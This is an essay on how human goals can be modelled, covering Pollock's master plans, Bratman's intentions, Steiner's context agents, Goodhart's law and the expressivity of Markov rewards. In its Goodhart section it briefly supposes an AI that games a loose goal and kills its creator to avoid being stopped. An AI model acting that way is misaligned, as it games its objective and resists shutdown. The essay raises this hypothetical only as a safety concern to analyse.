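The philosopher John Pollock (2006) argues in *Against Optimality* that advising a person to choose the partial plan with the highest expected utility fails, because a partial plan can always be extended. A decision theorist might give this advice even after accepting that people act on partial plans.

He first shows that plans matter. An agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck built to carry one ton. Delivering the gold is worth 10, delivering the silver is worth 6, and carrying both at once does expected damage of 4 to the springs. The best single trip carries both and is worth 12, but two separate trips are worth 16, ignoring the extra drive. An agent that ranked one trip at a time would carry both at once, so agents have to compare plans, which are groups of actions.

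Suppose an office robot must deliver a copy of a document to either of two offices. Delivery to the first office is worth 10 and to the second 8, so the first seems the better plan. But if recharging the robot's battery is worth 5, delivering to the second office and then recharging is worth 13, which is more than delivering to the first office alone. Delivering to the first office and recharging is worth 15, which is better still, and each further errand can improve the plan again. If an agent may adopt a plan only when no competing plan has a higher expected value, it can never adopt any.

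Moving the gold and moving the silver are separate errands, yet the right answer in that case came from combining them. So recharging shouldn't be excluded just because it has nothing to do with the document.

The additions would stop if each plan covered everything the agent might ever do. Pollock calls this a universal plan and shows that nobody could make one. An agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of its situation would need instructions for 2³⁰⁰ cases. That is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe, which he puts at around 10⁷⁸.

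His own proposal is to judge a plan by what it adds to the plans the agent already has. He calls all the agent's adopted and unfinished plans together her *master plan*, M. A change C may add plans, remove them, or both. Its value is the difference it makes to the expected value of the whole:

MEV(C, M) = EV(M changed by C) − EV(M)

An agent should make the change if this number is positive. Suppose a driver plans to fill up at one petrol station, then learns of a cheaper one. Adding the second stop to her plans would gain her nothing, because she can fill the tank only once, but replacing the first stop with the second would be an improvement. She can make this change without replanning her life, and she never has to establish that her plans are the best possible. They only have to keep getting better as she learns and thinks more.

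Pollock makes a strong case against ranking partial plans in isolation, but he still measures the master plan by its expected value, so his rule requires probabilities and utilities for whatever the plans will bring about. The driver can supply these. The woman who wants to do good can tell that a weekly lesson fits around her job, but she may have no idea how much value it adds to her life's plans or anyone else's. Pollock lets her act on an incomplete plan but doesn't explain how she should value it.

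### Whether deciding creates a reason

If intentions are commitments, they seem to give people reasons to act, which leads to what philosophers call the bootstrapping objection. Suppose a man is wondering whether to drive over a mountain pass in a snowstorm. The reasons for going have a weight of 4 and the reasons against have a weight of 5, so he ought to stay, but he decides to go. If his intention counted as a further reason with a weight of 2, the reasons for going would now outweigh the reasons against by 6 to 5, and he would have made the drive sensible merely by deciding on it.

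Bratman replies that an intention affects which options the man should weigh, rather than adding weight to either side. Given that he intends to drive, snow chains become relevant and dinner in town that evening is no longer admissible. Bratman calls the reasons that intentions provide in this way *framework reasons*. Their force comes from the benefits of planning in general, not from any authority of the decision to cross the pass. Planning helps people who have limited time and need to coordinate get what they rationally want.

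On this reply, an intention can still make some difference to what is reasonable. Bratman imagines going to the theatre and learning on the way that a string quartet is also playing. If he stopped to think, he might prefer the quartet. But thinking takes time, and a change could upset other plans he has built around the theatre. If the quartet is only slightly better, he does well to carry on, even though he would have chosen the quartet if he were starting from scratch. Usually he won't calculate any of this. He will rely on habits about when to reconsider, and Bratman counts a habit as reasonable if it serves him well enough in the long run.

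Bratman also holds that a person must reconsider her plan when changing course would obviously be better, even counting the time and effort of rethinking, unless she has some reason to distrust her judgment. A driver who sees cars sliding off the road, for example, can't justify keeping to his route on the grounds that sticking to plans is generally a good habit.

The limit matters in a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make her sick but not kill her. She gets the money before it is time to drink. Edward McClennen thinks she should adopt a policy of carrying out such plans, which would get her the money, and then drink the toxin. Bratman thinks she should reconsider in the afternoon, because she can see that she no longer has anything to gain from drinking. Since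 she can foresee this at midnight, she will probably fail to form the intention and miss the money. Bratman accepts that result because the alternative is to stick to a habit after it has stopped helping.

White (2020), in *Intention and Prediction in Means-End Reasoning*, argues that trying to avoid bootstrapping by deriving the reasons for the means entirely from the reasons for the end goes wrong when several options are permissible. For example, teaching adults to read and looking after the old are both good things to do. If only the merits of the ends counted, a woman who has decided to teach would have as much reason to take a course in nursing care as to buy reading books. Her decision must therefore make some difference. In Bratman's framework, it does so by making the reading books relevant and the nursing course a distraction.

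Philosophers still disagree about whether intending an end gives a reason for the means. Brunero, in *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, lists some who think it does and others who think it does only when the alternatives leave the choice open. Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version of the objection fails. He describes a philosopher who wrongly thinks himself better than average and concludes that his luck must change. The conclusion follows well enough from the belief, but it is just as unreasonable. If intentions work the same way, a foolish decision to drive makes buying the chains foolish too, and doesn't create a good reason to buy them.

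The objection is a reason not to model a commitment as a bonus in the utility function. Such a bonus would tip the snowbound driver's decision toward keeping the commitment, as the objection describes. Experiments are needed to tell whether people's commitments act like a frame or like a bonus.

### Where the ends come from

The planning theory accounts for two things that a utility function ranking the finished versions of the woman's day leaves out: she has a gap to fill before the bookstore closes, and she needn't think about the library. It also explains how she can pursue an end before its details are settled, and why she may reasonably keep to a plan that she wouldn't choose afresh. She can get some guidance from it without a complete ranking of outcomes, because she can notice that two of her plans clash before she knows how much either is worth.

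The theory explains much less about a person's top-level ends. Bratman assumes that practical rationality ultimately consists in satisfying rational desires, but he leaves open what makes a desire rational. Ferrero (2022) explains in *Introduction to Part 7* that a user supplies the goals in the simplest planning programs. Ferrero also summarises Bratman's later work, in which plans help a person govern her life from a stable standpoint over many years. This may explain how an end unifies her life once she has adopted it, but not why she adopted that end.

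Some ends change during planning. In *Desires and Defaults*, Thomason (2010) describes working out the details of a long-awaited holiday, finding that it would cost too much and require too much travel time, and deciding to visit fewer places. He proposes a logic that treats desires as provisional goals, which the planner can drop when they conflict with beliefs or with each other. The logic can identify the remaining choices, such as whether a wet hiker should walk two extra hours for dry clothes or stay wet. Thomason says that choosing between them requires something like numerical utilities.

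The holidaymaker drops some wishes and keeps others, but he had all of them at the start. By contrast, when the woman who wants to do good fills in her plan with "teach someone to read", she chooses a means and also decides part of what doing good will mean for her. This doesn't happen in Bratman's bookstore example, since paying by card instead of cash doesn't change what it is to buy a book. Steiner's context agents are an attempt to model the woman's case.

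## Context agents, which locate part of the goal in how a task is broken down

Suppose two women both want to do good. One teaches adults to read and the other visits old people in a care home. At the most general level they may have the same aim, but they differ in how they turn it into something they can do. Charlie Steiner's context agents can represent that difference. In *Hierarchical planning*, he describes a planner that takes an abstract action it has chosen, such as "do good", and makes it the goal of a new planning problem with its own options.

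### The parts of the model

A *context* is a small model of one part of the world. It is essentially a Markov decision process without the rewards, plus a rule for inferring the current state from everything the agent has done and observed. The agent supplies a reward function separately, so one context can serve many purposes. For example, a cyclist uses the same knowledge of brakes and junctions whether he is riding to the shop or the hospital.

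The agent as a whole has six parts:

- C, the set of contexts
- c₀, the starting context, where all planning begins
- R₀, the reward function for the starting context
- Act, the real-world actions, such as tensing a particular muscle
- Obs, the observations the agent can receive
- T, a function that takes a context and an action chosen in it, and returns a new context with a reward function to use there

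In symbols, when the agent has chosen action a in context c:

(c′, R′) = T(c, a)

In each cycle, the agent infers its current state, finds the policy that earns the most reward in the current context, and selects that policy's first action. If the action is a real-world one, the agent performs it, records what it observes, and returns to c₀ and R₀ to plan again. Otherwise, it looks up T(c, a), moves to the new context with the new reward function, and plans again there.

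On the grocery trip, the shopper starts in a context with states like "at home" and actions like "go to the store". His best policy begins with "go to the store". During planning, this action was a prediction that he would probably end up at the store. Once he chooses it, T turns it into an aim, and he plans how to reach the store in a context with actions like "put on my shoes". Choosing that action takes him to a context about feet and shoes, and further choices lead to tensing a muscle. He tenses it, notices where his foot is, and starts again from the top-level context.

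A context agent starts again from the top after every action, which is a strange way to describe a person. Bratman's planners save thought by not reopening settled questions, but a context agent discards the rest of each policy after one action, so it never settles anything. It behaves steadily only because its contexts keep producing the same results. Steiner calls this the simple case and says that the agents as he defines them would be impractical. One could repair the model by letting the agent stay in a context until it reaches its aim or something unexpected happens, which would bring it closer to Bratman's theory.

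### Contexts that lead back to each other

In most hierarchical designs, instructions travel only downward. The textbook section *Hierarchical Control* describes a stack of layers, each of which treats the layers below as a virtual body that takes its commands and gives it a simplified view of the world. Lower layers react faster and usually plan less far ahead.

There is some evidence that people plan in chunks like these. In *Neural Mechanisms of Hierarchical Planning in a Virtual Subway Network*, Balaguer, Spiers and colleagues scanned people's brains while they planned journeys on an invented subway. A traveller can think of a journey as a series of stations or, with less effort, as a few lines with changes between them. The researchers, who also call the lines "contexts", found that people's behaviour followed a hierarchically organised plan. But a subway line is only a group of stations,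 so the result supports the idea that people group states to save effort. It doesn't show that what a context leaves out can express a person's values, which is the more interesting part of Steiner's model.

Steiner's contexts also needn't form a stack. Any context can lead to any other, including one the agent has just left. In his example, the shopper is biking to the store when his light dies. He is now in the state "the light on my bike is out" within the bicycle context, and the best action there is "buy some batteries". That action leads him back to "go to the store", now with a different reward function.

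This freedom can lead to endless loops. If the second "go to the store" returned the shopper to the bicycle context with the same reward function as before, he would find the light out, decide to buy batteries, decide to go to the store, and find the light out again, without ever pedaling. The new reward function can break the loop if it makes riding or walking the best next action.

Steiner requires only that the agent eventually take a real-world action with probability 1, and he admits this is tricky to guarantee. It helps to include a context with only real-world actions, because an agent that arrives there has to take one. The agent will then escape every loop if it always has some chance of reaching that context. Suppose the shopper has one chance in ten of choosing to pedal on each pass through the loop. The chance that he is still deliberating after 50 passes is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1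 in 200, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. An agent that always makes the same choice in the same position would never leave the loop, so Steiner suggests adding some randomness to its choices.

### Why the shopper doesn't steal

Steiner points out that people can say "get some groceries" without adding that this means going to the store and not robbing the neighbour. A more concrete context fills in that detail.

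An invented example with numbers shows how much the detail matters. Food is worth 100 to the shopper, and each minute he spends costs him 1. Going to the store takes 40 minutes and gets him food 95% of the time. Taking food from the neighbour's kitchen takes 5 minutes and works 90% of the time. The two plans are worth:

store: 0.95 × 100 − 40 = 55
neighbour: 0.90 × 100 − 5 = 85

An agent that compares every physically possible plan by this reward will steal. A context agent with the same reward will go to the store if T sends "get groceries" to a context whose menu contains only "go to the store" and "stay at home", since staying at home is worth 0 and going to the store is worth more. The shopper doesn't steal because his menu leaves out theft. Someone who studied only his reward function would conclude that he wanted food quickly and had nothing against theft.

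One could instead deter the first agent from stealing by adding a penalty to its reward. A penalty of 31 is just enough, since it lowers the value of theft to 54, just below the value of going to the store. But if the road closes and the trip to the store takes 80 minutes, going there is worth only 15, and the first agent steals. The context agent still goes to the store. If the trip takes 100 minutes, it is worth −5, and the context agent stays at home hungry. This seems closer to how an honest person behaves on an ordinary day, when he doesn't consider theft. He might consider it if his children were starving, and the model allows for this because each state has its own set of actions.

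Another difference is that a menu excludes every option nobody thought of, whereas a penalty leaves those options open. If the first agent is penalised only for entering the neighbour's kitchen, it is still free to take food from a delivery van.

Some utility function over histories produces the same choices as the shopper's menus by giving all theft a very low value, for the same reason that some function fits a twitching robot. But to write down the shopper's function, a modeller would first have to find out what he would never consider, and that information is in his menus.

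The harder problem for Steiner is that people leave options off their menus for many reasons. Suppose the store also delivers, which would take the shopper 2 minutes and succeed 98% of the time, making it worth 96. He has never heard of the service, so his menu lacks both delivery and theft. He would be delighted if a friend mentioned delivery and appalled if the friend mentioned theft, but the formal model represents the two gaps in the same way. To know which gaps express his values, we need to know how he would react if they were filled, and none of the six parts of a context agent records that.

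### Goals and decisions in one piece

Steiner concludes that context agents have goals "in their own messier, more holistic way". "Holistic" here means that no single part of the agent contains the whole goal. The shopper's goal, for example, includes R₀, the menus in his contexts, and the rewards T assigns along the way. A context can also handle a goal whose parts have to fit together, such as the dinner of fish and white wine, as long as "fish and white wine in the basket" is one of its states.

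A drawback of the model, which Steiner acknowledges, is that a context agent's goal is hard to separate from its way of making decisions. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't have this problem. If she plans badly, she can give her utility function to a better planner, who will pursue the same goal more successfully. The shopper can't do this. If he gives a cleverer friend only his reward function, the friend will rob the neighbour. If he also hands over his contexts, he hands over most of his way of thinking, and the friend can be clever only within it. Steiner raises the same difficulty for AI, asking what it would even mean to give a context agent's goals to a superintelligence.

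He also warns that optimisation can be hidden, meaning that an agent can steer the world towards something that is absent from its starting context. The shopper's honesty is a harmless example. But suppose that years of advertising have shaped his T so that "get groceries" always leads to a context containing the shops of a single chain. The shopper will reliably spend his money there, and someone who studied only c₀ and R₀ would not learn why.

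Context agents can also be incoherent, because nothing requires the reward functions in different contexts to agree. Suppose the shopper will go 20 minutes out of his way to save £3 when running errands, but will pay £3 for a taxi that saves him 10 minutes when commuting. If he does both in one day, he loses 10 minutes and saves no money, even though each decision was the best one in its context. A planner with a single exchange rate between time and money would have avoided this loss, and Steiner thinks that protection is part of what he has "given up" by departing from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. People make this sort of mistake often enough that it may count in favour of the model as a description of how they behave, though not as advice on how to decide.

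### Two uses for the model

On what Steiner calls the practical reading, context agents are a way to make good plans with less computation by dividing the work, as Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez's robot does. Steiner isn't optimistic about this use, because he thinks that training a whole system end to end on a larger computer has generally worked better than clever structures of this kind. He also thinks context agents are badly suited to such training.

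Steiner sees more promise in an agent that learns contexts without people labeling its experience. Each context is an abstraction that makes sense of a part of the world, and learning programs can look for such abstractions. A new context would have to describe its part of the world well and consist of plans that the agent already knows how to carry out, which Steiner calls a thorny problem. The agent would also have to be curious, since it learns from its own interactions with the world.

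Under the normative reading, the question is whether context agents help us understand human values. Steiner found the answers to questions about utility functions unfruitful. We can instead ask which context agent a person resembles, which one would correspond to an idealised person trying to do good, and whether we can infer the contexts people use for certain kinds of plan.

Steiner says the two uses conflict, as the invented shopper shows. An agent that learned its own contexts might well form one about neighbours' kitchens. This context would describe part of the world accurately, and the agent could build it from its existing plans for walking, opening doors and carrying things. By the practical standard it would be an excellent addition, worth 30 more than the store every time. The shopper lacks it because he grew up among people who don't treat each other's kitchens as a source of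 food. For contexts to contain this kind of common sense, the agent must learn them largely from people. Steiner admits that this ruins his idea of letting the agent find contexts by itself.

The normative reading matters more for human goals because it treats the first woman's way of breaking down "do good" as part of what she wants, not just as a choice of means.

### Whether contexts protect a goal from Goodhart's law

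Steiner's most ambitious suggestion is that context agents suffer less from Goodhart's law. In the economist Charles Goodhart's original version, an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes this version and deals with cases in which people use a metric to improve something, then push the metric so far that more optimisation is useless or harmful. For example, test scores may be a decent guide to how well pupils read until their teachers start teaching to the test.

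The fear is that an AI given the goal "do good things" will find the easiest thing that technically qualifies, then kill the person who started it to avoid being stopped. In a context agent, the same goal might instead lead to a context for selecting a cause, then to a context for curing malaria, and then to curing malaria. In that case, Steiner writes, "everything is fine".

He compares this with GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-2 writes by predicting text and doesn't search for the output with the best consequences, so it doesn't search for loopholes. Contexts learned from people would similarly narrow the options to human-like ones before any maximising begins.

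He also likens the idea to a quantilizer, an agent that limits how hard it searches. Given a thousand plans of the kind people ordinarily make, a quantilizer might pick one at random from the best hundred instead of taking the very best, which could be an anomaly. On this view, the restriction is a sacrifice, because there may be a plan far better than any human-like one. On the normative reading of context agents, this is less of a concern. If people want to do good through things like curing malaria, then choosing among such things is a legitimate expression of their values, a view Steiner considers slightly existentialist.

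The argument is weaker when the hard optimising happens in a lower context. Suppose the woman has chosen "teach someone to read", and T takes her to a tutoring context whose reward is the number of points her pupil gains on a reading test. Reading stories together raises the pupil's score by 10 and, on the same scale, his actual ability by 10. Drilling the words that come up on the test raises his score by 25 and his ability by 3. Giving him the answers would raise his score by 60 and teach him nothing, but it isn't on her menu. (These numbers are invented too.) If she maximises the reward, she will drill him, and his ability will rise by 3 instead of 10. Goodhart's law still applies to the options on her menu, even though every context above this one worked as it should and the menu excluded the worst option.

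The agent returns to its starting context after every action, so it might notice the problem in a higher context, but only if that context has a state for the problem. The woman may notice and try something else if her general picture of teaching includes the possibility that a pupil passes the test and still can't read a bus timetable. But if it includes only "pupil improving" and "pupil not improving", and she judges improvement by the test, she will return to the tutoring context and keep drilling.

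Menus also give much less protection at the bottom of the hierarchy, where the actions are muscle movements, because theft uses the same movements as shopping. An agent that planned the whole grocery trip as muscle movements could end up stealing a neighbour's food, even though theft wasn't on its menu. Steiner's shopper is safe because by the time he plans movements, he is only trying to put on a shoe, and few ways of doing that would cause serious harm. So contexts help against Goodhart's law when menus are narrow or aims are small, but not when a context combines flexible actions with a large aim.

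### Who decides that the result is worse

In the tutoring example, drilling is worse than reading stories when judged by the pupil's ability to read. The blogger nostalgebraist has questioned whether anyone can appeal to such a standard without running into Goodhart's law again, in an argument relayed by Kaj Sotala (2020) in *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law*. According to the argument, explaining why it is bad to push a metric too hard requires saying that the results are worse, and so requires a way to judge results. But any such standard, examined closely enough, has Goodhart problems of its own.

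In the comments on Sotala's post, one reader objected that the real goal may be well defined but impossible to measure. If he gives to a charity that fights COVID-19, he wants fewer cases, and he doesn't want the charity to bribe people not to report them. Sotala replied that fewer cases is probably not the reader's ultimate goal either. The reader wants it for the sake of something like preventing deaths or helping society, and if he follows the chain back far enough, Sotala argued, he will probably reach something that isn't well defined.

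If Sotala is right, defenders of the normative reading have a good reply to the objection that human-like plans miss the best outcomes. At the top of the chain, where the woman wants "to do good", there may be no exact standard by which her choice of teaching falls short. The reply fails lower in the chain, because a pupil who has memorised the test but can't read a timetable has clearly missed something, even if nobody can define reading exactly.

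In a short comment on this discussion, Steiner wrote that he thinks people have a kind of "useful insanity" that lets them expect a strategy to go badly because of what they know about such strategies, without working out the consequences in the particular case. They apply this caution selectively, guided by more rules of thumb. For example, a teacher who has seen other classes taught to the test may distrust drilling even while her pupil's scores are rising. A context agent could have such caution built into its menus, but the caution would then be another part of the goal that is missing from the rewards. Steiner later wrote a series of posts, *Reducing Goodhart*, about how to discuss Goodhart's law without assuming that people have a single set of true values.

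### Looser networks and new ideas

A commenter on *Hierarchical planning* thought separate contexts were too rigid and proposed "a giant soup of models", many of them active at once and any of them able to point to any other. The model "I am in the store" would stay active during the whole visit, alongside a faster one such as "I am looking for noodles" and a slower one about shopping and then taking the bus home. Some models would mainly point to one another, as a person's ideas about chess strategy do, and such a cluster could be called a context. But these contexts would emerge from the network rather than be built into the agent.

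Steiner agreed that this would be more powerful and more like human thought, but he kept his tidier model because he wanted it to also resemble "how humans think of human thought". If we want an AI to have the goal of doing good, he wrote, its decisions should match our understanding of doing good. Separate contexts make it easier to state the agent's goal in terms a person can follow.

This is a reasonable choice for a model that is meant to guide people, since they can only accept or reject a standard they understand. But it makes the model less trustworthy as an explanation, because the shopper may think of his trip as a series of steps while many half-formed plans compete in his head. Steiner seems content with that. When another commenter recommended Bratman's work, he worried that it might get bogged down in what human planning "really is", whereas he wanted to know which models are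 useful.

The first commenter also suspected that the argument about Goodhart's law amounted to telling the agent not to think creatively, since creative thought makes connections that aren't immediately obvious. Steiner thought this was half right. A context agent can choose an action like "design a new solution", and it can find surprising answers by searching hard within a complicated context. T might also send it to a context that combines two others, though he wasn't sure an agent could learn to do this by imitating people. But its reward functions are valid only inside their own contexts and aren't designed to extend to new situations, even where a new way of seeing things would be apt. Steiner calls this limit "a key feature, not at all a bug". This fits his argument about safety, because an agent that can't apply its rewards in unfamiliar situations is less likely to pursue them there.

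The limit is harder to accept as a feature of human goals. Suppose that after a year of lessons the first woman finds that her pupils mostly want help with letters from the council, and she starts a weekly session for that. If the session was already among her options, the model can describe her change of direction as a change of state. If the idea was new to her, she has changed her contexts and perhaps T as well. But both are fixed in a context agent, and Steiner's cycle of planning and acting has no step that changes them.

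## The view that human goals are patterns spread over time

A context agent earns its rewards one step at a time, but some human goals don't divide up that way. Suppose the woman who teaches reading has promised her pupil a lesson every week until his exam in June. If each lesson earns a point, she scores more by giving thirty lessons and quitting in May than by promising only ten and giving them all. But she cares about keeping her word, and no single lesson shows whether she has. Keeping her word is a *temporally extended pattern*, a feature of a stretch of history that no single moment displays. Psychologists have looked for goals of this kind in people's choices, and computer scientists have built languages for writing them down.

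### Whether people care about the order of events

The usual economic model of choice over time adds up separate values. Each outcome x has a utility u, each period has a weight w, and the value of a sequence is:

V = w₁·u(x₁) + w₂·u(x₂) + … + wₙ·u(xₙ)

The model is separable, and an impatient person gives earlier periods more weight.

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, tested this on 95 Harvard undergraduates. When offered a free dinner at a fancy French restaurant or a local Greek one, 86% chose the French. Of these students, 80% wanted the French dinner after one month rather than two. But when they were to have both dinners, one after one month and the other after two, 57% put the Greek dinner first.

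No weights fit both answers. Wanting the French dinner sooner means that w₁ is greater than w₂. Putting the Greek dinner first means that:

w₁·u(Greek) + w₂·u(French) > w₁·u(French) + w₂·u(Greek)

Since these students like the French dinner more, this is true only if w₂ is greater than w₁. At least 37% of them must have given both answers. The pattern was the same when dinner at home replaced the Greek dinner. Most people eat at home on most nights anyway, so the second question did little more than remind the students that they were choosing between whole sequences.

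The same researchers asked 48 visitors to a Chicago museum to schedule two weekends away, one with an abrasive aunt who cooks horribly and one with former colleagues they liked. When the trips were this weekend and the next, 43 put the aunt first. When the second trip was 26 weeks after the first, only 25 did. When both trips were about half a year away, on consecutive weekends, 40 did.

In the separable model, someone who puts the aunt first gives the later weekend more weight. If she does this for every pair of neighbouring weekends, the weights rise week by week, so the weekend six months away must have more weight than this weekend. But 23 visitors chose as if it had less, and at least ten of them put the aunt first in both other questions. Loewenstein and Prelec compare the two visits to magnets, which act strongly on each other only when close together.

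People may save the best until last because they enjoy looking forward to it, or because they judge each event against what they have got used to. In *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, Frederick and Loewenstein (2008) suggest a simpler reading of the first aunt result, which is that people may just want to get her visit over with, and would want that even if it were the only one. This could explain the choice of the 43 visitors, but it doesn't as easily explain why so many changed their minds when the other trip was moved.

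The patterns people prefer also depend heavily on how they are asked. In an earlier study that Frederick and Loewenstein cite, 83% of respondents preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell by the same amount. Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Negative Time Preference*, wrote that most people find a steadily worsening series close to the least attractive pattern. But when Frederick and Loewenstein asked 100 people waiting for possible jury duty in Pittsburgh to spread 30 films, 30 massages and 30 severe headaches over eight years as they liked, about 47% of the sequences were flat, 26% improved and 27% got worse. A second study with 90 students at MIT also found no general preference for improvement. In both studies, how someone spread the massages barely predicted how they would spread the headaches.

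Frederick and Loewenstein think that ready-made sequences draw attention to the trend, while dividing up a fixed supply makes people think of equal shares. People could also spread massages evenly without caring about a pattern. If the fifth massage in a year is less enjoyable than the fourth, spreading them out gives a higher separable sum. So although the choices were hypothetical, these experiments give good evidence that many people don't maximise a separable sum when choosing between explicit sequences, but not that people generally want things to improve.

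### Endings and the shape of a life

People also don't judge a whole life by adding up the value of its parts. In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, the psychologists Diener, Wirtz and Oishi report three studies of how a life's ending affects how desirable people think it is. People rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly as more desirable than one with additional, mildly pleasant years. The researchers called this the James Dean Effect, after the film star who died at 24. People also rated a terrible life as more desirable if it went on for additional, moderately bad years, which the researchers called the Alexander Solzhenitsyn Effect.

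A sum over years predicts the opposite in both cases. But people might have averaged the years instead. Adding five years worth 6 each to thirty years worth 9 each raises the total from 270 to 300 but lowers the average from 9 to about 8.6. An average doesn't depend on order, so these two effects alone don't show that people care about the shape of a life. The better evidence is that people gave the end of a life a lot of weight in all three studies.

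In "Well-Being and Time" (1991), the philosopher David Velleman argued that the order of events affects how well a life goes, because later events can change the meaning of earlier ones. A life's well-being therefore isn't the sum of how well its moments go. In one example, ten unhappy years of marriage are followed by many happy years. If the couple became happy by working through their troubles, the bad years contributed to that happiness. If the happiness came from a divorce and a lucky second marriage, the bad years were just a loss. Velleman thought we could reasonably prefer the first life even if the two were equally happy at every moment.

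A graph of someone's happiness over time would look the same for both marriages, so on Velleman's argument a modeller also has to know how the events are connected. His argument doesn't explain the restaurant experiment, though, since a Greek dinner doesn't redeem or ruin a French one. People seem to have at least two reasons to care about sequences, and only the one Velleman describes has much to do with what makes a life go well.

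### Two rooms that have to match

Step-by-step rewards can't express some patterns. A decorator paints two rooms in turn, each either blue or green, and her only goal is for them to match. A Markov reward depends only on the current step, which we describe here by the room she is in and the colour she uses. That description doesn't record the first room's colour, so the reward for painting the second room can't depend on whether the two match.

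Let b₁ and g₁ be the rewards for painting the first room blue or green, and b₂ and g₂ the rewards for the second. The four possible outcomes score:

both blue: b₁ + b₂
both green: g₁ + g₂
blue then green: b₁ + g₂
green then blue: g₁ + b₂

As with the dinner of fish and white wine, the rewards for the two matching outcomes add up to the same total as those for the two clashing ones, here b₁ + b₂ + g₁ + g₂. So no choice of rewards can put both matching outcomes above both clashing ones. Discounting the second room's reward doesn't help, because it only rescales b₂ and g₂.

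A reward can still favor one way of making the rooms match. If each blue room earns 1, two blue rooms score 2, one of each color scores 1 and two green rooms score 0. The decorator will paint both rooms blue, and an observer might conclude that the reward captures her goal of making them match. But if the shop has only enough blue paint for one room, she will paint the other green, although she could have made them match by painting both green.

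Giving her a memory fixes this. Once the description of the second step includes the colour of the first room, blue after blue and green after green can each earn 1 and a clash can earn 0, so every matching outcome ranks above every clashing one.

### How general the problem is

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) studies the problem for reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error to collect reward. In its setup, Alice must convey a task to Bob, a learner, using only a reward function. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, or a partial ranking of histories of a fixed length. The paper proves that, for each kind of task, some environments have tasks that no Markov reward function can express.

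One of their examples reverses the decorator's problem by requiring an agent to choose different actions in two situations. In another, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. A Markov reward can easily favor "always left" or "always up" alone, but no Markov reward ranks all four such policies above every policy that mixes directions.

Some of the failures are less serious, because they come from requiring all acceptable policies to score exactly the same. If the decorator's goal were to have at least one blue room, three of the four outcomes would be acceptable, but any reward that scored those three equally would give two green rooms the same score. One point for each blue room gives scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, which puts all three acceptable outcomes above the unacceptable one. When the goal is for the rooms to match, no reward can put all the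 acceptable outcomes above the unacceptable ones.

Abel and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises only in contrived cases. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. They give an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or correctly reports that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. So a reward that captures someone's goal in her present job may have to change when she changes jobs, even if her goal stays the same.

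In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. The hypothesis, from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a reward. The paper starts with preferences over lotteries whose prizes are finite histories. Under its reading of the hypothesis, a Markov reward expresses such preferences if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*.

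Let t be a first step and let A and B be two ways of continuing, so that t·A is the step followed by A. The fifth axiom requires each step to have a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

In words, taking the step first can reduce the difference in value between A and B, but it can't reverse it. The official statement of the axiom avoids utilities and uses lotteries instead. When γ(t) is 1, the person must be indifferent between an even chance of t·A or B and an even chance of t·B or A. Both lotteries offer the same chances of t, A and B, and differ only in which continuation t comes before. If all five axioms hold, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus a discounted utility for the rest:

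u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(h)

The decorator violates the fifth axiom. Let A be painting the second room blue and B be painting it green. If the first room is blue, she prefers A, so u(A) must be greater than u(B), but if the first room is green, she prefers B, so u(A) must be smaller than u(B). The woman who would rather garden than help a friend move house, unless she has promised to help, also violates the axiom, because her earlier promise reverses her preference.

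Someone who satisfies only the first four axioms still has a utility function over histories, and Bowling and colleagues show how to turn it into rewards. The reward for a step t after a history h is the change in utility that the step makes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

These rewards always add up correctly, but calculating them can require remembering everything that has happened so far. The decorator needs to remember only one colour, while someone trying to raise a child well may need to remember much more. So the theorem shows that Markov rewards depend on a description of the present that includes the right facts about the past. It doesn't count against utility functions over whole histories.

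One can also keep several scores at once. Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markov rewards characterises it. Two scores are enough for the decorator, even without a memory. The first gives her +1 for painting the first room blue and −1 for painting the second room blue, and the second reverses the signs. She succeeds if neither total is negative. Matching rooms give her 0 on both scores, while mismatched rooms make one total −1.

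However, if she judges policies by their average totals, this solution lets her toss a coin between "blue then green" and "green then blue". Both averages would be 0, so the policy would count as a success even though the rooms clashed every time. Mixing two unacceptable options would produce an acceptable one, which violates the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues say that whenever multiple rewards express a goal that a single reward can't, at least one axiom is violated.

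*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) takes the results as a warning to designers of reward functions. Using a Markov reward to capture a purpose assumes that the purpose satisfies all five axioms, so designers should check whether it does. The paper recommends being open to other languages for expressing goals.

### Three languages for patterns

A simple goal is enough to compare three of these languages. A woman borrows one book at a time from her friends and wants to return every one.

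*Temporal logic* extends ordinary logic with expressions like "always", "eventually" and "until". Her goal is:

always (borrow → eventually return)

The formula is true of a history if, every time she borrows a book, she returns it at some later time. Returning nine books out of ten earns no partial credit. The formula also sets no deadline, so a borrower who keeps postponing the return hasn't broken the rule yet. She could add a deadline, or use "until" to require that she keep the book dry until she returns it.

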